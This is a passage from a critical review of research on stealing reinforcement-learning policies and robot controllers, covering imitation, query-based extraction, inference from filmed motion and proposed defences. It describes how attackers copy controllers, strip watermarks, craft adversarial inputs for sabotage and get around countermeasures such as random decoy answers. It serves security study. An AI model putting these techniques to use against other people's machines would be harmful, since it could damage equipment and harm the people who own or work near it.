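Chen and colleagues aimed to copy the policy itself. Their attacker watches the victim but doesn't know how the owner trained it. They argued that the training algorithm matters because policies from different algorithms behave differently even when they score the same. Their attack therefore identifies the algorithm first and then imitates the policy.

To identify the victim's algorithm, the attacker first trains policies, called shadow models, with each algorithm the owner might have used. Chen and colleagues considered five: DQN, PPO, A2C, and two more methods that combine a policy with a value estimate, ACER and ACKTR. They kept 50 shadow models per algorithm, all of which scored above a threshold, and recorded 50 sequences of actions from each, for a total of 12,500 sequences per game. They then trained a recurrent neural network, which reads a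 sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of earlier items, to identify the algorithm from the actions alone. To attack a victim, the attacker records it in several games and takes the network's most frequent prediction.

On CartPole the classifier was right 99% of the time for PPO, 95% for DQN, 82% for both A2C and ACKTR, and 54% for ACER. Its mean accuracy was 82.4%, compared with 20% for guessing. Three simpler classifiers averaged between 45% and 60%. Accuracy was higher on Pong, which has six actions instead of two, and the classifier recognised every DQN sequence there. An analysis of the Pong classifier suggested that the algorithms produce policies with distinctive patterns of action. For example, DQN policies tended to idle near the start of a sequence, while PPO policies made "down" moves throughout that helped identify them.

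The 82.4% accuracy may be an overestimate. Chen and colleagues split the sequences at random into training and test sets, so sequences from one shadow model almost certainly ended up in both, and the classifier could have scored well by recognising individual models. Their test on new CartPole victims makes this less of a concern. Mean accuracy fell only to between 78% and 80% when the victims were trained with different learning rates or twice the training steps, and to 71.6% when they had an extra network layer. The actions do seem to contain information about the algorithm, at least when it is one of the five that the attacker has prepared for.

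### Copying with the right algorithm and the wrong one

The imitation stage uses GAIL, which trains a copy against a classifier of its behaviour. The copy learns with the algorithm from the first stage. Chen and colleagues evaluated this stage only on CartPole, with PPO and DQN, although they claim in their introduction that the results cover "various tasks and algorithms".

With the right algorithm, the copies had a good chance of earning as much as the victim. In the run the paper shows in detail, the first round of imitation fell short of the victim's reward and the second matched it. The procedure measures the copy's reward after each round and starts again if it is too low, so the reported "100%" performance match describes the best of several attempts. The attacker must also have access to the score to measure the reward.

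With the wrong algorithm, copies rarely earned high rewards. When the victim was trained with ACER and the attacker imitated it with PPO, the copy never reached the victim's score in the run Chen and colleagues show. This is hard to explain, because PPO can learn CartPole, and all the victims except DQN used the same default network, with two layers of 64 units. A PPO network could therefore represent whatever the ACER network did. The failure may have come more from the instability of this version of GAIL than from any real obstacle to copying. Behavioural cloning, which doesn't depend on the victim's algorithm, would have been the obvious check, but Chen and colleagues report no comparison with it. Given what Foster and colleagues later proved about recordings and discrete actions, cloning might well have made the first stage unnecessary.

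The conclusion of the theorem that links extraction to imitation learning nearly restates its assumptions. The theorem assumes that the attacker already has an algorithm whose actions stay close to the victim's on every sequence of states, and that the actions on which copy and victim differ carry less reward than the permitted gap. It also requires the copy and the victim to come from the same "hypothesis class", meaning the same set of possible policies. Chen and colleagues read this as "the same training algorithm", but two algorithms can search the same set of networks, as PPO and ACER did here. One inequality is also printed the wrong way round. It allows the imitation error to exceed the error permitted for the extraction, when that should be the upper limit. Their experiments set the two equal, so the mistake doesn't affect the results.

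Their comparison of behaviour is the best evidence in either paper that the recordings gave the attacker something that training alone did not. They gave two policies the same states, sampled 100 actions from each, and computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of actions. For PPO, the divergence between copy and victim was below 0.05 on 97% of states, much as it was when they compared the victim with itself. A shadow model trained with the same algorithm, but without recordings of the victim, often diverged widely from it.

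However, the threshold is looser than it sounds. By the formula Chen and colleagues print, with natural logarithms, a victim that pushes left 61% of the time and a copy that does so 39% of the time have a divergence just under 0.05. The comparison is stricter for DQN, where both policies always pick their best action, and the divergence was zero or close to it on nearly all states. Both measurements cover states that they supplied, so the results don't show how the copy would behave after leaving the victim's path.

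Chen and colleagues also used their method for sabotage in Pong. They made 1,000 adversarial inputs on each attacking model, using the same gradient method as Behzadan and Hsu, and tried them on victims from all five algorithms. The inputs fooled the victims more often when they came from an extracted model with the victim's algorithm than when they came from shadow models with other algorithms. Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to the shared algorithm, which gives the models similar gradients. But the extracted model had also learned from watching the victim, and a shadow model with the victim's algorithm would have been needed to show whether this imitation also helped.

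### A watermark that the copy never learned

Some owners might tolerate outsiders copying a policy if they could prove the theft afterwards. Chen and colleagues tested whether a watermark would survive their attack. The watermark, from another 2019 paper by Behzadan and Hsu, is a trained response to a sequence of states that never occurs in normal play.

They trained three watermarked CartPole policies with each of A2C, PPO and DQN until the watermark was in place and the policies could score 195. They then extracted a copy of each policy and ran both victim and copy in ordinary CartPole and in the owner's verification environment, which presents the secret states, gives a point for each correct response, and ends the episode with a penalty at the first wrong one.

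The copies performed identically to the victims in ordinary play. For all three algorithms, however, they responded quite differently from the victims in the verification environment and earned different rewards. Copying had removed the mark, even though the attacker did not know it existed.

The copy had no examples of the marked behaviour to learn from, because the watermark was confined to five unusual states and the attacker recorded normal play. The result should hold for any method that learns from ordinary recordings, and for any mark that appears only in states the victim doesn't normally visit. It doesn't extend to marks in everyday behaviour, which an imitator would record along with everything else.

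The test also showed that the watermark is less reliable when a policy chooses its actions at random. The DQN victims did better in the verification environment than the A2C and PPO victims, which sometimes sampled a wrong response to their own secret sequence. Both research groups suggest randomness as a defence against copying, but neither tested it. Behzadan and Hsu would let the policy choose only among actions of similar value. Combining this defence with this kind of watermark would make ownership harder to prove.

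### An attacker who already has 250 policies

Before imitating the victim, Chen and colleagues' attacker trains 250 policies for the same game, each scoring above a threshold. An attacker who only wants a policy that plays CartPole well can use one of these instead of copying the victim's. There is also no watermark to remove, because the attacker's own policies never carried it.

Chen and colleagues estimate that the imitation stage takes about as many additional resources as training a new model from scratch, and it may need several rounds. They argue that the shadow models and the classifier only have to be trained once, since the attacker can use them against any number of later victims, and that starting from a shadow model could speed up the imitation. This helps an attacker with many victims in one game, but a different task would require new shadow models and a new classifier. Chen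 and colleagues expect the attack to work on robot navigation and motion control as well, but they didn't test either. If a robot policy took months and a large budget to train, training dozens of shadow models per algorithm would cost many times more than the policy itself.

Behzadan and Hsu's attacker could also have trained a policy without the victim, so neither paper is good evidence that an attacker benefits from stealing a policy by observation. To show a benefit, an experiment would have to withhold the reward or the simulator from the attacker, or use a task where training takes far more resources than obtaining recordings.

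A saboteur, who wants to make someone else's robot fail, gains nothing from simply owning a policy that works. Being able to train their own policy therefore matters only if that policy would stand in for the victim's as well as a copy would.

### Stand-ins that never saw the victim

*Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposed that an attacker does not need a close copy of an agent to craft adversarial inputs against it. On this view, the inputs transfer as long as the attacker's model has learned a related task, because it will then use input features in a similar way. The attacker would therefore not need recordings of the agent's play.

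By contrast, newer results on Atari games suggest that simple attacks are much weaker when made on a substitute policy. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested adversarial inputs made on substitutes that had trained separately from the victims. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the DQN victim averaged 19.83 without an attack. FGSM lowered that to −20.31 using the victim's own gradients, but only to 18.38 using a substitute's. The substitute worked better in Breakout, where it lowered the DQN's score from 356 to 118, compared with 34 using the victim's own gradients.

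He and colleagues trained their Pong substitute with A2C, and one of the victims was trained with A3C, a closely related algorithm. FGSM lowered that victim's score by only three quarters of a point. This is some evidence against Chen and colleagues' explanation that a shared algorithm makes gradients similar, although He and colleagues deliberately gave their substitutes different networks from the victims'. The result also makes it more plausible that an attacker needs an actual copy of the victim.

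More elaborate attacks worked without a copy of the victim. The method from He and colleagues uses a transformer (a type of network that processes sequences) to plan each change based on the previous ones. It learned only from records of the substitute under attack, and lowered the same Pong victim's score to −18.34. An older method called EDGE lowered it to −9.22. This paper calls for some caution because, for Qbert and Space Invaders, nearly all the average scores under attack through a substitute match those under attack with full access to two decimal places, which separate experiments would be unlikely to produce. The Pong and Breakout figures don't have this problem. He and colleagues did not test a copy of the victim, so how much better a copy would do than a substitute remains unknown.

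Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) come closer to the comparison that Behzadan and Hsu left out in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*. The victims are policies trained to drive simulated cars and fly simulated drones while obeying a safety limit. The attacker has 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour (6,000 steps in total) and a matching environment with its task reward, and sends the victim no queries.

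The attacker uses the recordings and some practice to train three networks: a policy for the task, a model that predicts the next observation, and one that scores how far an observation is from those in the safe recordings. At each step, the attacker searches for a small change to the current observation that would make the attacker's own policy steer towards a high-scoring state, then gives the altered observation to the victim. Fan and colleagues compared this with other attacks that had no more access to the victim, including random changes of the same size. Their attack caused more safety violations than any of the others in 12 of 15 combinations of task and size of change. They also ran it on one physical mobile robot.

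The comparison with the random baseline shows that the attacker's models contributed something noise could not. But Fan and colleagues require only safe demonstrations of the task, which could come from another policy instead of the victim. Keeping every recording of the robot private would therefore not rule out this attack if the attacker could record another machine doing the same job safely.

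## A controller copied by sending it invented sensor readings

The attackers in the CartPole and Pong experiments could practise in the game and see its score. The attacker in *Stealthy Imitation* (Zhuang, Nicolae and Fritz, 2024) could do neither, and had no recordings of the victim at work. This attacker has only query access, which means sending a controller a list of made-up sensor readings and receiving the commands it would give the motors. The attacker knows how many numbers to send, but not what each one measures or which values are possible. Zhuang, Nicolae and Fritz say theirs was the first attack to steal a policy under these conditions. All their experiments ran in simulation.

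*AI Model Stealing under Realistic Threat Models* (Zhuang, 2025), a doctoral dissertation from Bosch's research programme, describes two situations in which someone might attack this way. In one, the attacker reaches a stranger's controller over a network and knows nothing about the machine it runs. In the other, the attacker could experiment with the machine, but this would take too long, risk damage or attract attention. The dissertation leaves out controllers that take camera images, because an attacker would already know that pixel values run from 0 to 255.

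### Why the methods for image classifiers fall short

People who copy image classifiers face a milder version of the same problem, since they may have no pictures like those the victim was trained on. In *Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020), the victim sorted small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes with 95.5% accuracy. A copy trained on its answers to photographs from a closely related dataset reached 93.5%. The best copy reached 66.6% when the queries were pictures of house numbers, and 37.2% when they were handwritten digits. Pure noise can work even less well. *MAZE* (2020), which describes a similar attack, reports that a copy trained on noise queries had only 0.11 times its victim's accuracy on CIFAR-10, about what guessing would achieve.

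Truong and colleagues' answer was to train a second network, a generator $G$, to invent the queries. It turns random numbers $z$ into images on which the copy $S$ and the victim $V$ disagree, while the copy learns to agree with the victim on those same images:

$$\min_S \max_G \; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[L\big(V(G(z)),\, S(G(z))\big)\big]$$

To improve the generator, the attacker has to know how the victim's output changes as an image changes. The victim doesn't reveal this, so the attacker estimates it by making small random changes to the image and querying the victim again. With 2 million queries, the copy reached 99% of the victim's accuracy on house numbers, and with 20 million it reached 92% on CIFAR-10. Later attacks on image classifiers need fewer queries. *Stealix* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the generator with an image model that someone else had already trained on a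 vast range of pictures.

Neither approach transfers easily to a controller. No ready-made model can produce plausible readings for an unknown machine. Truong and colleagues' generator can be trained from nothing, but only if the attacker knows the range of valid pixel values. In a controller, one input might be an angle between −3 and 3 and the next a pressure of around 100,000. A generator trained to find inputs on which the copy and the original disagree may also produce states the machine can never reach, where matching the original doesn't help the attacker. Zhuang, Nicolae and Fritz adapted earlier data-free attacks to control tasks as baselines, and their own method consistently outperformed them.

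### Searching for plausible readings

The attacker in *Stealthy Imitation* tries to work out which readings the controller normally receives, and then clones its answers to readings like those. The first guess is that every reading follows a Gaussian (normal) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, independently of the others. The attack then repeats four steps:

1. The attacker draws readings from the current Gaussian, sends them to the victim and records its commands. A wider Gaussian gets more queries.
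2. The attacker trains a copy on these pairs by behavioural cloning.
3. A classifier $\hat R$ learns to tell the copy's commands from the victim's. It gives values near 1 to the copy's and near 0 to the victim's. Both sets of commands answer readings from the same Gaussian, so the readings themselves don't give the game away.
4. The attacker moves the Gaussian towards the readings for which the classifier most confidently recognises the victim.

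For the last step, each reading $s_i$ with the victim's command $a_i$ gets a weight $w_i = -\log \hat R(s_i, a_i)$. The new mean and variance of each sensor are weighted averages:

$$\mu' = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad \sigma'^2 = \frac{\sum_i w_i (s_i-\mu')^2}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If the classifier can't tell the copy from the victim, $\hat R$ is 0.5 and the weight is about 0.7. If it gives the victim's command a value of 0.05, the weight is about 3. Suppose the copy is easy to recognise whenever a certain sensor reads above 0.5, and impossible to recognise otherwise. One round then moves that sensor's mean from 0 to about 0.58. If the copy is easy to recognise at both extremes, below −1 and above 1, the mean stays at 0 and the standard deviation grows by about a third. Repeated rounds can therefore reach ranges much wider than the first guess.

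The classifier comes from GAIL, where it trains the copy directly. Here it only decides where to ask next.

The attacker has no machine to test the copy on, so they also need another way to judge which round's Gaussian was best. In every round, they train a new network on the same number of the victim's outputs and measure its error on outputs left out of the training. They keep the Gaussian with the *highest* error. Once the queries set aside for the search run out, they use the remaining queries on readings from that Gaussian and train the final copy from scratch.

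### Is a policy harder to imitate where it was trained?

Choosing the distribution on which imitation is least accurate makes sense only if a policy is harder to imitate in the states it was trained for. Zhuang argues that a policy behaves in complicated ways within its domain and more simply outside it, where it had too little training. To check this, Zhuang, Nicolae and Fritz compared the fresh network's error with the divergence between the guessed distribution and the true one. The rank correlations ranged from −0.78 to −0.84, so the policy tended to be harder to imitate on guesses that were closer to the true distribution.

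The victims' design may explain this. They are small networks that squash each command into the range from −1 to 1. When sensor readings are far outside the familiar range, the raw output usually becomes very large, so the squashing pins the command at one end. Almost any copy can learn to output 1 every time. Near the states the machine visits, the commands have to vary to keep it upright, which is harder to learn.

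If this explanation is right, the attack needs a starting guess that isn't too far off. The three simulated robots in the main tests report angles in radians and speeds in metres or radians per second, so most of their readings lie within ten or so of zero. A Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 already overlaps with many of them. On a machine with a pressure sensor that always reads about 100,000, the first queries would all describe an impossible state. The victim might give the same pinned command every time, the copy would match it perfectly, and the classifier would have no difference to follow. (Many engineers rescale readings before the network receives them. An attacker who can send rescaled values directly would have a much easier start.)

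The correlations also describe the trend over many guesses, but the attack uses its remaining queries on the single guess with the highest error. Even with a correlation of −0.8, that guess could still be poor.

### What the copies could do

The main victims were policies for three simulated robots, trained with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| Task | Queries | Return ratio |
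|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg, hopping) | 5 million | 97% |
| Hopper | 50 million | 98% |
| Walker2D (two legs, walking) | 50 million | 101% |
| HalfCheetah (two legs, running) | 50 million | 47% |

On Hopper, increasing the queries tenfold from 5 million improved the copy by only one percentage point. These are strong results for an attacker who started without knowing what the sensors measured. Invented readings also scatter around the victim's usual path, which should limit compounding error.

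The HalfCheetah copy is much worse, and the number of readings and motors doesn't explain it, since the standard versions of Walker2D and HalfCheetah both have 17 readings and six motors. The independent Gaussians may be part of the reason. Joints move together in a running gait, so drawing each joint's angle separately will produce many postures the robot never adopts. But this would affect Walker2D too, so it can't fully explain the difference.

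None of these figures measures behavioural match, so even the Hopper copy could stumble in different places from the victim.

Zhuang, Nicolae and Fritz also copied policies for a simulated Panda, a commercial robot arm with seven joints, though they describe the experiment as the theft of a "real-world" robot's policy. They downloaded the victim policies from Hugging Face, a site where people share trained models. The copies had a return ratio of about 100% at reaching for a point, 70% at picking up and placing an object, and 21% at sliding an object to a target. Sliding may be hardest because the arm can't correct the object's path once the object has left the gripper.

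For these tests they set the attack's starting Gaussian from the true distribution of the victim's states, which an attacker who knew nothing about the machine could not do. The Panda results therefore give little evidence about whether the attack can find the right range for an unfamiliar arm, its main claimed achievement. They do show that cloning from independent random readings can work for simple arm movements when the attacker starts in the right region. The dissertation's conclusion that the attack was validated "across industrial control and robotic systems" overstates the evidence from simulated walkers and a simulated arm.

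### Fourteen hours of questions

At 100 queries a second, 5 million queries take about 14 hours and 50 million take nearly six days. Someone with undisturbed access to a fast networked controller could manage either. But if a building's cooling controller answers only once every five minutes, 5 million answers would take more than 47 years.

Besides speed, the attack requires a controller that accepts readings from outside and returns its commands to the sender. The controller also has to treat each query separately. If it smooths its readings over time or stores earlier ones, its answer to an invented reading depends on what the attacker sent before. The attack must also go unnoticed. A real joint can't jump from one end of its range to the other and back within a fiftieth of a second, but independent random readings constantly show such jumps, so even a crude plausibility check would catch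 them.

The most vulnerable policies are those that run on a server, which receives readings from a robot or an industrial machine and sends back commands. An attacker with stolen login details could pose as such a machine. Controllers are usually on board the machine and wired to its sensors and motors, which makes them much less exposed. The attacker would have to feed false signals into the wiring, and the machine would carry out the resulting commands, so millions of responses to random readings could easily wreck it.

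An attacker who has the controller on a bench can disconnect the motors and send it invented readings as fast as the chip can process them. Truong and colleagues note that the number of queries matters less once the victim is available offline. But such an attacker has probably bought or taken the whole machine, and could log its sensor readings and commands while it works, which would reveal the true range of every sensor within minutes.

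It is also unclear what a thief would do with the copy. Running it requires a machine with the same sensors in the same order and units. A thief who has such a machine has access to the environment, so the attack's main advantage, not needing that access, disappears. If they also had a simulator and the score, they could train their own policy, since soft actor-critic usually learns these three tasks within a few million simulated steps.

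Sabotage is a more convincing motive. Zhuang suggests that an attacker could use the copy to prepare further attacks that stop the controller or damage its equipment. The estimated distribution is also somewhat useful in itself because it reveals information about the machine. A reading that centres on 9.8, for example, probably comes from an accelerometer, which registers gravity at 9.8 metres per second squared. If the owner updates the policy without changing the conditions it was trained for, the attacker could reuse the estimate to copy the new version with fewer queries.

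The dissertation says the number of queries needed "remains high" and suggests choosing queries more cleverly as future work. *Stealix* reduced the number needed to copy image classifiers, but no comparable improvement is known for controllers. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, says there are still few extraction attacks on policies trained by deep reinforcement learning. It presents two as advances, *Stealthy Imitation* and Chen and colleagues' attack with GAIL.

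### Random answers to impossible readings

Zhuang, Nicolae and Fritz also propose a countermeasure. The owner knows which readings are valid and the attacker doesn't, so the controller can respond correctly to valid readings and with random commands to all others. With this protection, the return ratios fell to 0%, 7% and 4%.

The countermeasure works because the attacker keeps the Gaussian that gives the fresh network the highest error. Random answers are the hardest to imitate, so the error is now highest for guesses far outside the valid range, and the attacker keeps the wrong Gaussian. The countermeasure also misleads the classifier, because a copy trained on random commands settles near their average and is easy to tell from the victim. Even a nearly correct guess can produce few true answers. If each of 17 readings independently had a 90% chance of being valid, and one invalid reading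 made the whole query invalid, only about 17% of queries would get a true answer.

Zhuang argues against simply ignoring invalid queries because that would reveal where the valid range ends, but random answers can reveal it too. The victims in these experiments always give the same command for the same valid reading, so an attacker can send each reading twice and conclude that it is invalid if the answers differ. Starting from one valid reading, the attacker could then find both ends of every sensor's range by repeatedly halving the search interval. With 20 halvings for each end and two queries per halving, 17 sensors would take 1,360 queries, a tiny fraction of the budget. This assumes that each sensor has its own fixed limits.

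An owner could block this test by computing the false command from the reading with a secret formula, so that the command looks random but is always the same for the same reading. The attacker could then send two almost identical readings, since most policies would return almost identical commands and the secret formula would not. A better decoy would be a second network that gives smooth, plausible and wrong commands. It would have to be at least as hard to imitate as the real policy, or the attack would return to readings in the valid range.

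An attacker who already knows the valid range doesn't need any of these tricks. Manufacturers publish joint limits and sensor specifications, and an attacker who stays within them never receives a false answer. The attacker would still have to find out which valid readings are common, but could do so by running the original search within those limits.

The countermeasure is even less effective against someone who observes normal operation, because all the readings they record are valid and come with genuine commands. At 100 readings a second, ten minutes of logs contain 60,000 examples, enough to compute the mean and spread that the original attacker has to search for. If this observer also has query access, they can query small variations on the recorded readings, most of which will be valid too. The attack by Fan and colleagues would not trigger the countermeasure while building its models,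 because it needs no queries at that stage.

Protection of this kind usually makes a model less useful to honest users. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes defences that add controlled noise to a model's inputs or outputs, and *Let Them Steal* (2026) finds that stronger noise makes language models worse for honest users. Zhuang, Nicolae and Fritz claim to avoid this trade-off because valid queries still get correct answers. That is true in a simulator, but on a physical machine a sensor can fail, or someone can push a robot into a position its designers never expected, and the controller would then send random commands to the motors. The owner could widen the valid range to prevent this, but that would also give the attacker more correct answers. A safer version would send random answers only over the network and keep a separate emergency response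 on the machine.

*Let Them Steal* also lists a defence that leaves the answers unchanged but makes the client do some computation for each query, with the amount depending on the query. Sending 50 million queries would then take much more computation. But if a controller has to answer 100 times a second, the client would have less than ten milliseconds to do the computation for each query. The defence would therefore have to reserve the extra work for queries that look suspicious, and an attacker who sends readings from normal operation would look like an ordinary customer.

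## Controllers estimated from a machine's motion

An attacker who can only film a robot can't send it invented sensor readings and has no recorded commands to clone. The attacker can try to infer the commands from the robot's motion, or learn to predict the motion directly. Researchers have done both on simulated tasks and small laboratory robots. Traffic researchers have also learned to predict the motion of production cars, for purposes unrelated to theft.

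### Working out the commands from the motion

An inverse dynamics model estimates an action from the states before and after it. For example, if a 2-kilogram cart gains 0.1 metres per second in a tenth of a second, and only its motor pushes it, the motor must have applied 2 newtons. One equation is enough for the cart, but an attacker can train a network to estimate the actions of a legged robot with unknown friction and loads.

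Torabi and colleagues (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, combined such a model with cloning. An attacker who followed their method would take four steps:

1. Run a machine of the same kind with random commands, and record each command along with the states before and after it.
2. Train a network on these records to predict the command $a_t$ from the two states $s_t$ and $s_{t+1}$.
3. Apply the network to each pair of successive states in the film of the victim, which gives an estimated action $\tilde a_t$ for every step.
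4. Clone the policy from the pairs $(s_t, \tilde a_t)$ in the usual way.

The network in step 3 uses only the part of the state that describes the machine. For an arm, this would be the joint angles and not the position of the cup. The estimated actions are the commands that would have made the attacker's own machine move as the victim did. A copy that will run on that machine needs these commands, even if the victim's motors received different ones.

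Random commands seldom take a machine to the states it reaches when performing its task. A walking robot given random commands falls over at once, so the inverse dynamics model gets no examples of the commands used in walking. A variant of the method therefore repeats the procedure, replacing the random commands with new data from the latest copy of the policy. *Imitating Unknown Policies via Exploration* (2020) reports that this can make the inverse dynamics model worse, because the early rounds often produce misleading actions and the model is then retrained only on those. It proposes keeping the original random data and adjusting how much the model learns from each set.

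Two other papers make the method more practical for someone with a camera. *Augmented Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (2020) adds self-attention, which lets the inverse dynamics model give more weight to the part of an image that reveals the action. *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation* (2018) first uses the recordings alone to train a policy over "latent" actions, which are placeholders for whatever caused each kind of change. The learner then needs only a limited number of interactions with the environment to match the placeholders to real commands, so a thief could do most of the work before getting hold of a machine.

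An attacker still needs a machine or a simulator at some point. This is easy to get for a game, because anyone can run the same program and press the same keys. *Video PreTraining* (Baker et al., 2022) applied inverse dynamics to Minecraft videos, though the players it copied were human.

Physical machines add two difficulties. The first is measurement error. To get from positions to forces, the attacker has to subtract successive positions to find velocities, and then subtract successive velocities to find accelerations. If each position has an independent error of typical size $\sigma$, and the frames are $\Delta t$ apart, the typical error in the acceleration is

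$$\frac{\sqrt{6}\,\sigma}{(\Delta t)^2}$$

At 30 frames a second, an error of one millimetre in position becomes an error of 2.2 metres per second squared in acceleration, more than a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity. A camera four times as fast makes the acceleration error sixteen times larger unless it also measures position more precisely. The attacker can average over many frames, but this blurs the quick corrections that keep an unstable machine upright, which a copy of the machine would also need.

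The second difficulty is that some commands do not affect the motion. An arm lifting a cup moves the same way whether it grips gently or almost hard enough to crush the cup. A copy that guessed the grip force wrong would match the filmed motion but drop or break the cup.

### Candidate controllers from a known reward

Sajid, Shen and Shoukry (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers*, avoid both difficulties by assuming that the attacker can see the commands. The attacker records exact pairs of state and action, as someone who had tapped a robot's wiring might, but can't choose the states and may see only a few. The victim is a neural network used as a feedback controller, and Sajid and colleagues wanted to estimate what it would do in every state, including those the attacker hasn't recorded.

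A recording alone cannot provide this, so their attacker also uses knowledge of how the owner trained the controller. The attacker knows the network's architecture and approximately knows the reward and the dynamics. Let $J(\theta)$ be the expected total reward of a controller with parameters $\theta$, with later rewards discounted. Training adjusts the parameters to increase $J$ and ideally stops at a peak, where the slope of $J$ is zero in every direction. This may not be the highest peak, so the attacker tries to list all the points with zero slope before watching the victim.

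In this offline phase, the attacker lays a grid over the possible parameter settings. At each grid point, they change one parameter at a time by a small step $c$ and estimate how much the reward changes. They then fit a regression to these estimates to approximate the slope between grid points. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying logical and numerical conditions, finds a setting where the approximate slope is zero within a margin of error. It then looks for another setting at least a distance $b$ from the first, and continues until it finds no more.

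The margin has to be wide enough that the victim's real parameters can't slip through. For parameter $j$ it is

$$e_j = c\,L_{g_j} + \frac{2m}{c} + \zeta_j + \eta\,\big(L_{\hat g_j} + L_{\tilde g_j}\big)$$

The constants written $L$ limit how fast the true slope $g_j$, the fitted slope $\hat g_j$ and the sampled slope $\tilde g_j$ can change between settings. The first term is the error from measuring a slope over a finite step. In the second, $m$ is the largest error the attacker can make in $J$ from not knowing the reward or the dynamics. The last two terms cover the regression's worst error at the grid points ($\zeta_j$) and the further error possible between them, where $\eta$ is the grid spacing.

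Sajid and colleagues used $c = 0.05$ in their experiments, so dividing by $c$ multiplies a mistake about the total reward by 40. A larger step would reduce this term but increase the first. The best compromise is $c = \sqrt{2m/L_{g_j}}$, which leaves an error of $2\sqrt{2mL_{g_j}}$. An attacker who learns enough about the reward to cut $m$ to a quarter therefore only halves this part of the margin.

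If the margin is right, at least one candidate lies within $b$ of the victim's parameters. Let $G$ be the most that the controller's action can change per unit of change in its parameters. With $b$ no larger than $\psi/G$, one of the candidates $\hat\theta$ satisfies

$$\max_s \big\| \pi_{\hat\theta}(s) - \pi_{\theta^*}(s) \big\| \le \psi$$

where $\theta^*$ stands for the victim's parameters and $\psi$ is a tolerance the attacker chooses. The guarantee covers every state, recorded or not, which makes it a much stronger kind of behavioural match than agreement on the victim's usual path. It doesn't tell the attacker which candidate is the good one. In the online phase, the attacker watches the victim and strikes out every candidate whose action differs from the victim's by more than $\psi$ in any recorded state.

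Sajid and colleagues tried this on two small simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum upright and getting a car from the bottom of a valley to the top of a hill. They ran the online phase 25 times on each task, from different starting states, with 150 observations per run.

| | Pendulum | Mountain car |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance $\psi$ | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Candidates from the offline phase | 2,047 | 9,136 |
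| Candidates left after 150 observations | 1 to 13 (average 4.24) | 2 to 23 (average 6.13) |
| Largest error of one surviving candidate, over sampled states | 0.037 | 0.463 |

In the standard version of the pendulum task, 150 observations take seven and a half seconds. It is impressive to narrow 2,047 candidates to about four in that time.

The mountain-car result is weaker than it looks because the tolerance of 0.55 is more than a quarter of the command range, which runs from −1 to 1 in the standard continuous version. The pendulum's tolerance of 0.04 is only 1% of its standard torque range of −2 to 2. When the victim drives the car at full throttle, a copy could push half as hard and still pass. In the run that Sajid and colleagues show in detail, three candidates survived, and one of them exceeded even this tolerance in states the victim hadn't visited, which the 150 observations could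 not have revealed. Sajid and colleagues compared the candidates' parameters and actions with the victim's, but they report no test in which a candidate drives the car or balances the pendulum.

The offline phase will not scale to the networks that run robots. Going by the paper's notation, the pendulum controller had 11 parameters. Sajid and colleagues describe the mountain-car controller as three layers with 13 neurons each. If the third layer is the output, it has about 235 parameters, and a grid with only two values for each would contain about $10^{70}$ points. They can't have evaluated nearly that many, and a coarse grid widens the margin $e_j$ and lets in more false candidates. They also estimated the constants $L$ and $G$ from data, but the guarantee needs upper limits, and a sample can miss the place where a function is steepest.

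A simpler attack might have done as well on the pendulum. An attacker who knows the architecture and has 150 exact pairs of state and action could fit the 11 unknown parameters directly, without knowing the reward. Sajid and colleagues don't report such a comparison. The offline phase should matter more when there are too few recordings to determine the network, but then the network is also too large for the grid.

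The same attacker would have trouble working from film. In the standard pendulum, an error of 0.04 in the torque corresponds to an error of 0.12 radians per second squared in the angular acceleration. To infer the torque that precisely from three successive frames, 0.05 seconds apart, the attacker would have to measure the angle to within about 0.007 degrees. Averaging over more frames would allow less precise measurements. So would a wider tolerance, but it would rule out fewer candidates. An attacker who didn't know the reward would first have to infer it by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

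### A robot that poses as an obstacle

A mobile robot in a warehouse or on a pavement has to avoid obstacles, so anyone can make it react by getting in its way. Li, He and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Intelligent Attack against Mobile Robots with Obstacle-avoidance*, used this to learn a robot's avoidance rule. Their attacker is a second robot that does not know the victim's goal or software and has no access to its commands. It watches the victim's position and drives close enough for the victim to treat it as an obstacle.

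The attacker first needs the victim's motion. It records the position $(x_k, y_k)$ at regular intervals $\tilde T$ and computes

$$v_x = \frac{x_{k+1}-x_k}{\tilde T}, \qquad v_y = \frac{y_{k+1}-y_k}{\tilde T}$$

Two positions are enough for the speed and the direction of travel. A third gives the acceleration and the rate of turning.

The attacker then measures how far away the victim can detect it. It starts a long way in front of the victim, which is heading straight for its goal, and moves closer in small steps until the victim turns. The distance at that moment is the detection radius. Next, the attacker starts at the victim's side and moves round towards the front at that radius until the victim reacts. This gives one edge of the detection area, and repeating the process on the other side gives the other edge.

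These trials also reveal the goal. After each encounter the victim turns back towards its destination and travels in a straight line, so the lines from different encounters cross there. With imperfect measurements they don't cross at a single point, so the attacker uses least squares to find the point that fits them best. Li and colleagues consider it sufficient to have three lines with 30 recorded points each.

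To learn the avoidance rule, the attacker moves to random places inside the detection area and records six numbers at each: the angle between the victim's heading and its goal, two components of the victim's velocity, its acceleration, and the distance and bearing between the two robots. One interval later, the attacker records how far the victim moved and how much it turned. Support vector regression then fits a function that predicts the victim's movement and turn from the six numbers. This method ignores errors smaller than a set threshold and penalises larger ones, which gives it some resistance to noise.

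This attacker controls part of what the victim's sensors report by choosing where to stand, so each approach works like a query. It can't produce physically impossible readings, and it has to wait for the victim to move. But it needs no network connection, and the victim can't stop reacting to its sensors without running into things.

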